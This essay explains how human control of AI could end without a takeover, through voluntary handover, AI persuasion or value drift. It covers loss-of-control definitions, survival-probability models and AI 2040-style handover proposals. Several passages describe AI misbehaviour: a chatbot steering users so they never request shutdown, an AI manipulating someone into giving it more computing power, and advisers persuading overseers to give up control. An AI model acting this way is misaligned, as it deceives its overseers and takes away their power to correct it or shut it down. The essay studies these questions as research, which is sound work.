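# How human control of AI could end without a takeover: voluntary handover, persuasion and value drift

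## What human control of AI means and how it could end without a takeover

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's continuing ability to direct, correct, replace or shut down AI systems, and to decide the major questions about their own future. Most writing on how people might lose that ability concerns takeover, in which AI systems gain control by force, sabotage or disobedience, against the will of the people in charge. Control could also end without a takeover if people chose to give AI final authority, if the AI systems that advise them persuaded them to do so, or if people came to want different things after generations of living with AI. An exit is any end of human control other than a takeover. People disagree about whether particular exits would be disasters or improvements.

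Suppose the world's governments set up a council of twelve people to oversee a superintelligent adviser, an AI far better than any human expert at almost every intellectual task. The council has an off switch, which engineers test once a year. A century later the council no longer rules, although the adviser has obeyed every order and the off switch has always worked.

Perhaps the founders meant from the start to hand over power if the adviser proved itself. They wrote down the tests in advance, and over forty years the adviser passed them. The council then voted to give it final authority over law, budgets and defence, with no right to take that authority back. The adviser had accepted every earlier order, and it accepted this one too.

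Or perhaps the founders meant people to keep the final say permanently. The adviser briefed their successors every week, and over the decades it convinced them that human vetoes caused more deaths than they prevented. They still wanted a safe and prosperous population, as the founders had, but they now believed that their own office stood in the way, so they stopped using its powers and eventually closed it.

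Or perhaps nobody argued for giving up control. People came to get their schooling, news and much of their friendship through AI systems, and by the fourth generation few saw the point of governing themselves. Seats on the council fell vacant and no one applied for them, even though the off switch still worked.

In these stories, the controllers, meaning the people or bodies who hold control at a given time, gave up control or let it lapse without any AI disobeying anyone.

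### What control consists of

The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) separates three human capabilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey what it should do. Control, which the agenda defines narrowly, is the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation when comprehension and instruction fail. The simplest example is unplugging the machine, which overrides every other order.

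*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from what people want rather than from the machine, and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It stresses that people must remain able to revise those goals. A council that could stop its AI adviser but not give it a new goal would have only part of what most people mean by control. To control an AI, people need to understand well enough what it is doing and be able to change its goals, override particular decisions and shut it down.

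Control does not require approving every action. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a shepherd with a dog controls the flock without commanding each sheep. Similarly, a delivery company controls its deliveries while its drivers decide how to drive. Control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. The council could let the adviser set every bus timetable and still decide what public transport is for.

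People can have formal authority over an AI system without being able to use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards, and a person who approves decisions without being able to evaluate them. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that people who have nominal control but cannot exercise it in practice have lost control.

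Control also depends on whether the controllers are willing to use their powers, which is harder to judge. A council that never overrules its adviser may just have a very good adviser. A reasonable test is whether the controllers would use their powers if they had cause to, and whether they would learn of that cause. A contented but watchful council passes this test, while one that no longer cares, or that learns about the world only through the adviser, may fail it with the same legal powers. The change from one condition to the other can happen without any event that people would notice. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes how a more capable tier of government could displace a less capable one just by performing visibly better on more and more problems. It compares this to the Roman dictatorship and modern emergency powers, which have tended to expand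 and become normal when the conditions that kept them in check weakened.

### Whether a willing handover counts as a loss

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists "loss of control" among four systemic risks that developers must assess. Yet a policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) collected definitions from governments, companies and researchers and found no agreed meaning. The definitions differ most clearly on cases where controllers give authority away on purpose.

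Many definitions of loss of control depend on disobedience. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, lists AI systems that act contrary to instructions, change safety constraints "without authorization" or subvert shutdown mechanisms. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes a system that "diverges from authorised constraints" until its operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or restore a safe state. The council rewrote the adviser's constraints when it voted to hand over power, so the adviser is acting within them and the council has not lost control by these definitions.

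The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the exclusion explicit in the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). The distinction that matters to him is between power held by rogue AI and all other power, including power held by AIs that are neither rogue nor under human control. He treats which kinds of human control over AI are good or even permissible as a separate question, particularly if AIs' interests matter morally. But he still sees a risk in voluntarily giving AIs power. An AI that already runs the police and the army has much less left to seize if it later goes rogue, so he places loss-of-control scenarios on a spectrum according to how much of the AI's power people had given it beforehand.

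Other definitions are based on the outcome. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe AI systems that come to operate "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to systems "outside of human control", with no clear path back, and notes that people could bring this about by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. Read literally, both definitions would cover the council's vote, since it came with no right of recall. They would not cover a grant that the council could revoke the next year.

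The literal reading does not settle what researchers study, though. Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter to active loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine oversight. They set aside passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control wears away, and take up part of it under risks to personal autonomy. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, do something similar. They borrow four types of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy:

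- Explicit control, in which the AI follows direct orders.
- Implicit control, in which it applies common sense to the orders.
- Intention-based control, in which it works out what people probably want.
- Delegated control, in which it acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for a command.

On this account, delegating everything would amount to losing control. Uuk and colleagues nevertheless leave delegated and passive routes to loss of control out of their review of 19 empirical studies. Neither work offers much evidence about these routes, but that is because they fall outside the scope of both, and it doesn't suggest that they are unlikely.

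Chin and colleagues give the widest definition. They include the spread of an ideology that favours giving up goal-setting to AI among the things that could go wrong for humanity as a whole. Under their definition, people who hand over administration need not lose control, because they keep it at the level that matters if they can still reset the goals. Letting AI choose the goals does count as a loss, even if people do it willingly.

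A broad definition is more useful for studying how human control could end without a takeover, because a narrow one leaves those cases out. Its drawback is the word "loss", since a council that hands over power after forty years of tests could fairly say that it lost nothing and that the handover was a good final use of its authority.

### Decision, belief and value

In a handover, people entitled to do so give AI final authority. Some writers call this a "handoff", and some openly advocate it. An essay from the research organisation Forethought argues that if people hand off to AI, they should choose AIs that reason carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even where these depart from current practice. The author worries that other AIs would lock in this century's moral beliefs. The essay grants that someone could oppose any handoff and still prefer this kind of AI if one happens.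 There may be no single decision to hand over authority, since it can also pass to AI through many small delegations, a process researchers call gradual disempowerment.

Persuasion can affect human control of AI by changing what the controllers believe or choose. It works through communication, whether the reasons given are good or bad, and it is called manipulation when it bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Burtell and Woodside (2023) point out in *Artificial Influence* that AI can persuade people without anyone intending it. Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language, and he became convinced that the chatbot was sentient, which Google had not intended. Burtell and Woodside warn that if machines held most of a society's persuasive power, people's beliefs might come to follow those of the few who run the systems, or whatever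 the systems have incentives to promote.

The boundary with takeover is unclear here. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) records the term "control inversion" for a situation in which the AI comes to control its controllers. An adviser that deceives the council against its instructions is disobeying, which falls under takeover, but an adviser that changes the council's mind while answering its questions as asked is not.

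Value drift is unintended change over time in what people or societies want or think is right. Chin and colleagues give the small example of a research community that starts out wanting to publish good research and ends up wanting to publish a lot of it, without anyone having argued for or formally adopted the new goal. Drift is not bad in itself, since values have always changed, often in ways that later generations are glad of.

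These exits overlap. Every decision rests on beliefs, so even the planned handover depended on the council believing that the adviser had passed its tests, and the adviser may well have written the test reports. The exits can also follow one another, so that the same outcome could be described as any of the three. For example, long reliance on AI may change what a generation cares about. That generation may then find the case for handing over control more convincing than its grandparents did, and its council may vote to do so.

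The classification still helps, because it shows what would have to change for people to take control back. After a handover, the controllers may regret their decision within a year but no longer have the power to reverse it. People who have become convinced that they shouldn't rule might need only new evidence or a second adviser to change their minds. After value drift, there may be nobody left who wants humans to be in control.

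### Why obedience does not close the exits

Much technical research aims at corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction and shutdown. Even if that research succeeds completely, an obedient AI will take charge if people order it to.

Yampolskiy's paradox, which Uuk and colleagues repeat, is that no system can fully carry out the order "Disobey my orders". The council could give a more practical version by telling the adviser to make all final decisions from now on, whatever the council says later. If the adviser complies, human control ends. If it refuses, it has disobeyed, and the council learns that it never had the power to decide whether to give up control, one of the largest questions about its future. Designers could build either kind of AI, and requiring obedience does not tell them which to build.

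Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, show more exactly what obedience leaves out. In their model an AI acts, a person then asks it to shut down or lets it continue, and the AI responds. Write H = 0 for a request to shut down, S = 0 for an actual shutdown, and U for how well things go by the person's own standards, with zero as a neutral level. They set three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Whenever the person asks for a shutdown, one follows.
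- Vigilance: the person asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information available, the expected value of U is lower if the AI continues than if it stops.
- Caution: E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0. Shutting the AI down leaves the person, on average, no worse off than neutral.

Carey and Everitt prove that an AI meeting all three conditions, obedience, vigilance and caution, has a non-negative expected value for the person. Obedience alone does not guarantee this. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It could obey every request to stop while steering the conversation so that the person never makes one. An AI that lacks caution can make itself indispensable, and then even a perfectly vigilant person has no reason to switch it off. An organisation is in this position when it cannot run its services without the system it is supposed to oversee.

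Even the full set of conditions has limits that matter for a council meant to last for centuries. The property holds only between a particular AI and a particular person, so the council would have to establish it again whenever new members joined. It also covers little besides shutdown. Carey and Everitt note that such an AI could still influence a person's mood, preferences or other instructions, provided it did enough good at the same time. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person would let it continue because it would still be doing more good than harm.

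### Why an exit might be final

In a probability model, an absorbing state is one that a process never leaves after entering it. Being broke is an absorbing state for a gambler who plays until his money runs out. He can go from having money to being broke, but he can't go back because he has nothing left to bet.

Human control looks more like having money, in that having it now does not guarantee having it later. A council has to keep control every year, but a single exit from control is enough to end it, so even a small yearly chance of exit can add up to a large one over a long enough period. Carlsmith similarly concedes that solving the alignment problem, in his sense, does not bring "permanent safety" from rogue AI, and he thinks that seeking such finality is a way of trying to control the future too much.

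How much this matters depends on whether people can regain control once it ends. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) builds its framework on the difference between control that is extremely difficult to regain and control that is impossible to regain, and treats the impossible cases as locked in indefinitely. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy argues that any decision to put AI in charge should come with an "undo" button, and notes that some of the paths under consideration don't have one.

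If people can take back control from an AI whenever they like, they have kept the final say and only delegated, even if the arrangement lasts a long time. After a complete handover, they either have no way to take back control or need the AI's agreement. The AI might agree if they asked, but they could not force it to. Persuasion can leave people able to take back control, and those who have changed their minds once may do so again. Value drift can also leave them able to, but with nobody who wants to. Their values might later drift back, though this would be less likely if the AI systems that taught and advised them were by then reinforcing the new values.

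## How chances of exit add up over long periods

Suppose the council of twelve has a constant 0.1% chance each year of losing or giving up control. It will probably still be in charge after a century, but almost certainly not after ten thousand years. Basic probability theory shows why, and what would have to be true for human control to last forever.

### The survival formula

The hazard rate is the chance per year that human control ends, given that it has lasted so far. Each exit has its own rate. Any one exit is enough to end control, so the rates add:

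h(t) = h₁(t) + h₂(t) + h₃(t)

Here h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the rates of handover, persuasion and value drift at time t. Takeover and human extinction would add further terms. Setting those terms to zero describes a world where AI systems always obey and humans do not go extinct, so human control can end only through handover, persuasion or value drift.

To last t years, control has to get through every short stretch of time along the way. The chance of getting through a stretch of length dt is about 1 − h(t)dt, which is almost the same as exp(−h(t)dt). Multiplying all these chances together adds up the exponents, which gives

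S(t) = exp(−H(t))

where S(t) is the probability that control survives to time t and H(t) is the total hazard up to then, or the area under the hazard curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the same formula for the survival of civilisation. The total hazard is not itself a probability and can be greater than 1. A total of 0.1 leaves control a 90% chance of surviving, a total of 1 leaves 37%, and a total of 10 leaves about 0.005%.

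At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the council's total hazard reaches 1 after 1,000 years, which gives it a 37% chance of still being in charge. After 10,000 years, the total hazard is 10 and the chance is about 0.005%.

Preventing one kind of exit has a limited effect because the other risks continue to add up. Suppose the annual chance of losing control is 0.05% through handover, 0.03% through persuasion and 0.02% through value drift. A perfect defence against persuasion would raise the chance that control lasts 1,000 years from 37% to 50%. If people also ruled out handover, leaving only drift, control would have an 82% chance of lasting 1,000 years but only a 14% chance of lasting 10,000.

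### When control could last forever

Control has a positive chance of lasting forever only if the total hazard over all future time is finite. A constant hazard, however small, fails this condition because the total grows by the same amount every year and eventually passes any limit. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, draws the same conclusion about anything that can end only once, from a species to the data on a hard drive.

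A hazard that shrinks fast enough does meet the condition. If it totals 0.1 in the first century and halves in each century after that, the total over all time is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2. The chance that exit never happens is then exp(−0.2), or about 82%. Eubanks converts a falling risk like this into the length of time at the starting risk that would be equally dangerous, which for the council is two centuries.

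The philosopher Toby Ord gives a similar example in *The Precipice* (2020), which Michael Aird quotes in *What Is Existential Security?* The example concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's potential. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% but fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

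An exit can also be certain even if the hazard keeps falling forever. If the hazard is proportional to 1/t, for example, it halves each time the elapsed time doubles. The cumulative hazard then grows like the logarithm of time, which is very slow but has no limit, so the chance of never exiting falls towards zero.

The table shows the chance that human control survives on five paths, each with a total hazard of 0.1 in the first century.

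| How the hazard changes | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 37% | 0.005% | almost 0 | 0 |
| Halves every century | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Falls by a tenth every century | 52% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Falls as 1/t (0.1 divided by the number of the century) | 75% | 60% | 38% | 0 |
| Halves every century, but never falls below 0.001 per century | 82% | 75% | 0.004% | 0 |

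The last column can be misleading. Exit is eventually certain on the 1/t path, but for more than a million years that path gives better odds of avoiding exit than the one where the risk falls by a tenth every century. It is therefore the better path for people who care about the next ten thousand years.

Of the five paths, the one where the risk falls to a floor above zero may be the most realistic. In the company growth model from *Zipf's law and maximum sustainable growth* (2010), a company's risk of failure declines with age, as it does in real data, but levels off above zero because some causes of failure affect companies of every age. Similarly, a council could learn to resist every argument it has heard and still face a small, constant chance that a new member will find one of them convincing.

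Human control does not need to last forever. Aird calculates that a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years. For human control to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the average risk of losing it would have to be about one in ten million per year.

### What changes if people can regain control

These calculations treat every exit as final. Suppose instead that people who have lost control regain it at a rate r per year. Over a long period the number of returns has to match the number of exits. If p is the share of time under human control, exits happen at an average rate of hp and returns at r(1 − p). Setting the two equal gives

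p = r/(h + r)

If human control had a 0.1% chance of ending each year and, once ended, a 1% chance of returning each year, people would be in control about 91% of the time in the long run. Periods of control would last a thousand years on average, and periods without it about a century. If the yearly chance of return were only 0.01%, people would be in control 9% of the time. These long-run shares would be the same whether the world began under human or AI rule.

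If r is zero, the share is also zero. The absorbing state is then the irreversible handover, not human control. This holds even if everyone welcomes the handover.

People would probably find some exits easier to come back from than others. With a separate return rate for each exit, the share of time under human control becomes

p = 1/(1 + h₁/r₁ + h₂/r₂ + h₃/r₃)

Suppose handover, persuasion and drift occur at the earlier rates of 0.05%, 0.03% and 0.02%, and people need an average of 10,000 years to recover from a handover, 50 from persuasion and 1,000 from value drift. They would then be in control about 16% of the time. Preventing persuasion altogether would barely change that figure, because people recover from it quickly. If recovering from a handover took an average of 1,000 years instead, the figure would rise to 58%.

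Even if most exits are temporary, a permanent one eventually ends human control. Suppose the chance of an exit is 0.1% a year and one exit in ten is permanent. People would then have control for 10,000 years in total, on average, however quickly they recovered from the temporary exits.

### Whether the hazard would fall

Researchers have long used the same mathematics to argue about whether existential risk will fall. Some hold the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. *Duration of the Time of Perils* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects technology to protect people from natural disasters, biological threats and the effects of nuclear winter. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a well-run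 society gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard could rise at first and then fall fast enough that its total over time stays finite.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, he notes that people who think the risk is high today usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. Each country also has a reason to leave the cost of safety to others. Even if the danger does pass, humanity's chance of getting through it depends heavily on how long it lasts. At a risk of 20% per century, Thorstad's model puts that chance at 64% for two dangerous centuries, 11% for ten, and about one in 70,000 for fifty.

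The optimistic arguments about extinction apply poorly to the exits from human control. Vaccines and asteroid defences don't stop a council from voting to give up its powers. The argument from wealth is also weaker. One reply to Thorstad, posted under *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, is that people will spend more and more on avoiding death as they become richer and smarter. That seems right, but they may not value governing in the same way. Keeping control means giving up whatever a better decision-maker would have achieved, and that loss grows as AI improves, so a rich society might decide that control is no longer worth keeping.

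The hazard could therefore rise. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model in which the risk of extinction grows with the logarithm of consumption, so steady economic growth adds the same amount to the hazard every year. If the hazard of exit started at 0.1% a year and rose steadily by 0.1 percentage points every thousand years, human control would have a 22% chance of lasting the first thousand years, compared with 37% if the hazard stayed constant.

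There are also reasons to expect the chance of exit to fall over time. The risk may be highest at the beginning, when superintelligent advice is new and nobody has experience of resisting it. The number of good arguments for giving up control may also be limited, and a council that has heard and rejected them all is less likely to be persuaded by hearing them again. However, its successors would be hearing them for the first time, so the risk could rise again unless members live for a very long time or the council's judgement is passed on in some other way.

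### Whether AI could keep an institution stable for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technologically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They don't claim that anyone will build such an institution.

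The Bible records too little of what its writers thought for anyone to know what they would say about a new technology. An institution with AGI could store whole minds, either digital copies of human brains or AI systems that had studied the founders' views in detail, and consult them on hard cases. Digital error correction would keep the stored data intact, and keeping copies in many places would protect it from local disasters. If each of five copies has a 1% chance of destruction in a year, and the copies fail independently, the chance of losing all five in the same year is one in ten billion. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) proves that the number of independent copies need only grow with the logarithm of time for the data to have a positive chance of lasting forever.

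Even with an intact record, the goals of the AI systems acting on it might change, because the systems have to learn about a changing world and learning might alter their values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For an important decision, it could start many fresh copies of the original system, give them the evidence in different orders and let them compare their conclusions. If some line of thought kept changing the systems' values, a sufficiently cautious institution could keep them away from it, even if that halted progress in philosophy.

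The institution would also have to survive the threats that have brought down governments in the past, which Finnveden and colleagues list as foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that favours new values, and rebellion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and fell after 12 years. An institution that already dominated the world economically and militarily would have no foreign rivals, and AI systems that stayed loyal could do all its essential work and watch for threats. Ageing may matter less than it seems. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, suggests that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if people didn't age.

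They are confident that a society could preserve information and prevent disruption, but less confident that it could keep its AI systems' goals fixed, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They think stability on Earth for millions of years is especially achievable, since it is compatible with complete stagnation. They also think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it met an alien civilisation.

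If they are right, human control could become permanent too, because people might use the same methods to secure it. Finnveden and colleagues observe that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering some stable state will eventually enter one. The long-run outcome then depends on which one it enters first. If people permanently secure control at a rate s and permanently lose it at a rate h, the chance that they secure it first is s/(s + h). With s at 0.5% a year and h at 0.1%, that chance is 83%.

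Someone would have to want to secure lasting stability. Karnofsky (2021) notes in *Weak Point in "Most Important Century"* that most of today's governments do not aim to keep things as they are forever, since elected officials are supposed to improve people's lives. He thinks this could change once technology leaves less room for improvement, and that stability for billions of years is possible if enough of society is digital.

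A more serious difficulty is that the proposed institution is stable largely because it doesn't depend on people, whereas human control does. Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that resist all change except from a chosen source, such as democratic voting. Such an institution could protect the council from invaders for a million years, but it wouldn't prevent voluntary handover, persuasion or value drift, because all three work through people's own choices.

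Removing every chance of exit would mean overruling people. In a footnote, Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution with three aims: to stay in power, to obey its population and to avoid interfering with what people believe. If the population comes to want a different system, the institution has to give up at least one of these aims. An AI with orders to preserve human control would face the same choice when the council voted for a handover. It could let digital copies of the founders decide whether to block the vote, but that would give a generation that died long ago power over the living.

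Copies also offer less protection when they can all fail together. Eubanks shows that any constant chance of losing every copy at once, however small, brings the chance of lasting forever back to zero. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared risks to dominate in practice. Copies of one AI system share its flaws, and a majority vote among them removes random errors but not a mistake they all tend to make. Likewise, a thousand self-governing cities would be a good safeguard if their people changed their minds independently, but not if they all took advice from the same AI.

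Stagnation, which Finnveden and colleagues treat as a fallback, can also backfire. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a society that stops developing keeps the hazard rate it had when it stopped, and if that rate is above zero, catastrophe is eventually certain. Stagnation would preserve human control for a very long time only if the yearly chance of exit were already tiny.

The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* therefore applies more directly after a handover than before it. An AI government could use resets, copies and surveillance to keep its goals fixed, without needing any person's views to stay the same. That would reduce r, the rate at which people regain control, perhaps almost to zero. There is no equally strong reason to think the same technology would reduce h while people are still in charge.

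### What the model leaves out

No one knows the rates, because no one has yet governed with a superintelligent adviser. The figures of 0.1% and 1% illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

When the hazard rate is uncertain, the chance of lasting a long time is higher than the average rate implies. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) considers something with a constant hazard of unknown size. Suppose the council thinks its hazard is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 1% a year. At the average rate of 0.5%, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be 0.7%. Averaging the chance of survival over all possible rates gives about 10%, because the low rates account for most of the cases in which control survives.

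If the council lasts 1,000 years, its chance of lasting another 1,000 is about 50%. Its estimated hazard falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time it has lasted, because survival is evidence that the hazard was low all along, not because the council has become safer. A long record of human control would therefore justify some confidence, but not the conclusion that control had become permanent.

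A council that believed from the start that permanent control was possible could learn more from its own survival. Suppose the hazard began at 0.1% a year, and the council's members gave a 20% chance that it would halve every century and an 80% chance that it would stay constant. After 1,000 years of unbroken control, they should put the chance that the hazard is falling at about 36%, and after 10,000 years at more than 99.9%.

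The model also treats the exits as separate, when each can make the others more likely. If the yearly chance of a handover stays at 0.05%, human control has a 61% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If there is also a 0.1% chance each year that people stop caring much about governing themselves, and this makes the yearly chance of a handover ten times higher, the chance of control lasting 1,000 years falls to 28%, even though the loss of interest never ends control directly. A handover could also be harder to undo if the generation that made it had been persuaded that people govern badly, so the return rates depend on the exits too.

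Value drift is also hard to describe with a hazard rate, which applies to events that happen at a particular moment. Values can drift for centuries before people stop wanting control, and the chance of an exit during that time depends on how far values have already moved.

Exit rates depend on who the controllers are. A single ruler could hand over power after one conversation, while an electorate of a billion might take decades to decide. A council that chooses its own successors may keep picking people who agree with it, which protects it from some new ideas but leaves it exposed if its members share a weakness. Every change of membership can change the rate, so one measured carefully for one council might be badly wrong for the next.

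## How people could hand authority to AI by choice

People could hand authority to AI in a single vote, or through thousands of small delegations that nobody thinks of as a handover. They could also give AIs political rights and later find themselves outnumbered, or appoint an AI to settle disputes between rival states. These routes differ in who decides, how much authority AI receives, and when people lose the power to take it back.

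### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

That last moment can be hard to spot, because people can come to depend on an AI's goodwill before they let it decide anything important. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, therefore distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they put AI systems in a position to seize power and rely on them not to. They hand over decisions when AI systems settle the important questions in practice, even if a person still formally approves them.

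People already trust AI and hand decisions to it on a small scale. A programmer who lets an AI write most of a program is trusting it, since it could have hidden a security flaw that she would never notice. If she also stops choosing how to organise the program and just presses a key to accept each suggestion, she has handed over decisions too. The draft compares a country that does this to a kingdom with a child king and a grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but the vizier's views are a better guide to whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour.

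People can entrust AIs with critical work long before they give up formal authority. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, people have placed that trust in AIs by about September 2027. Thousands of copies of one AI are by then helping to guard the network they run on and designing their own successor. Company heads and politicians go on arguing and issuing orders for months, and the AIs obey. The AIs turn out to be hostile, which makes it a takeover, but people would have been just as dependent on friendly AIs in the same position.

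A commenter on the draft objected that this idea of trust is too vague to use. If they all acted together, employees could destroy their company and workers could expropriate shareholders, yet nobody says that shareholders have "handed off trust" to the working class. The draft's author liked the analogy and admitted some dissatisfaction with the terms. The commenter is right that nobody could date the change exactly, but it still helps to ask who, under any given arrangement, could stop people from taking their authority back if they changed their minds tomorrow.

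### A single explicit grant

In the simplest route, a body entitled to do so, such as a parliament or the council of twelve, votes to give an AI final authority over some or all of government. The vote can still be reversed if soldiers, police and data-centre staff answer to people, because the next parliament or council can declare the grant void, whatever its wording. Once the AI controls the army, the police and the data centres, a repeal takes effect only if the AI complies.

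The most detailed proposal for such a grant is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence and to open their AI research to each other. Scott Alexander, an essayist who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries then pause in the mid-2030s at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these AIs in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably want what people intend.

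Around 2040, when people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, they give the AIs what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government, which includes control of nuclear weapons. People keep the policy layer, so the American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day decisions. If either leader attempts a coup or orders a nuclear attack for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses.

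Alexander favors the handover because he thinks the dangers left by then come mostly from people. Arms control treaties lapse, governments cheat, and a nuclear war could start at any time. He wants aligned AIs to have the final say over the means to do such things. They would not have to build superintelligence right away, and he would let them take until 2100 if they said they needed that long to do it safely. In the scenario they begin soon after the handover, which he says is because the story needed it.

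Before 2040, the plan takes elaborate steps to stay reversible. According to an unofficial *Executive summary*, China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where each would be exposed to the other side's forces. If the deal collapsed, the computing power built under it would be destroyed or lost. After the handover, however, a president can't be free to reclaim the missiles whenever he likes, because he could then launch them. The AI can prevent a reckless launch only if it can refuse to give the missiles back.

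Someone or something would also have to decide where the line between the two layers falls. Ending an election early might be a lawful emergency response or the first step of a coup, and moving troops to a border might be a matter of policy or the start of a war. If the AI decides which orders count as policy, it also decides how much authority people have kept. Alexander expects that once superintelligence arrives, the AIs will help chart humanity's future "in consultation with human governments", which would probably shrink human authority further.

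According to the summary, the handover is by far the most speculative part of the scenario, and the authors confine it to an epilogue. A common complaint is that it happens too fast. Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that he would prefer a slower handover, as would the researcher Richard Ngo and the scenario's own authors.

### Alexander's five forms of AI rule

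Three months after introducing *AI 2040*, Alexander set out a wider range of possibilities in his essay *Against Against Handover*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the essay distinguishes successionism from handoverism. Successionism is the view that AI should replace humans as rulers, even at the cost of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds the handoverist view plausible.

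An illustration in Parekh's article places five forms on a slider that starts from human rule today: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first name seems to refer to Turkey's army, which saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic founded by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and removed elected governments in 1960 and 1980 before letting civilians rule again. A Kemalist AI would presumably leave politics to people and step in only to protect the constitution. President Claude, named after the AI company Anthropic's model, suggests an AI as head of government, and Parliament of Angels suggests a legislature of many benevolent AIs. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud.

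In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes Alexander as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo, a scientist and critic of the idea, believes that Alexander favours this fifth form.

The list below ranks the forms roughly from most human authority to least, taking the first four names in their ordinary sense. The handover in *AI 2040* fits near the top.

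| Form of rule | What the AI has the final say over | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Threats to the constitution | Ordinary politics |
| *AI 2040* handover | Nuclear weapons and attempted coups | Day-to-day policy |
| President Claude | The work of the executive | Laws, and perhaps who governs next |
| Parliament of Angels | Laws | How to live within those laws |
| Night Watchman | Any use of force | Whatever they can arrange without force |
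| God | Everything | Whatever the AI leaves to them |

The ranking is least certain for the Night Watchman. Someone living under it might have more personal freedom than under a parliament of AIs that passed laws about everything. But people can live as they like and still have no power over the rules, and a watchman with a worldwide monopoly on force could keep its rules in place forever.

The order would change if the forms were ranked by how easily people could reverse them. Voters could remove an AI president that had to stand for election every four years, despite its wide powers. They could not vote away a guardian's narrower powers, because a guardian has to be out of reach of voters and politicians to protect a constitution from them. The guardian would therefore be the greater concern for an institution meant to last thousands of years.

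### Delegation one decision at a time

People could also hand authority to AI without voting to do so. Managers, officials and officers could each delegate a task because an AI does it faster or better, without anyone deciding how much authority AI should have overall.

Suppose checking one of an AI's decisions takes £1,000 of an official's time, and a mistake costs £50,000. Checking pays for itself if it catches a mistake more often than once in 50 decisions. If the AI improves to one mistake in 500, checking every decision costs £500,000 for each £50,000 mistake it prevents, so any sensible office would stop checking.

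That calculation leaves out how the checks benefited the office as a whole. Officials who check decisions keep the skill to make them, can train their successors, and would notice if the AI began to behave differently. A single check adds almost nothing to these benefits, so the office can drop each one without a noticeable loss. After it has dropped them all, nobody there can do the work without the AI.

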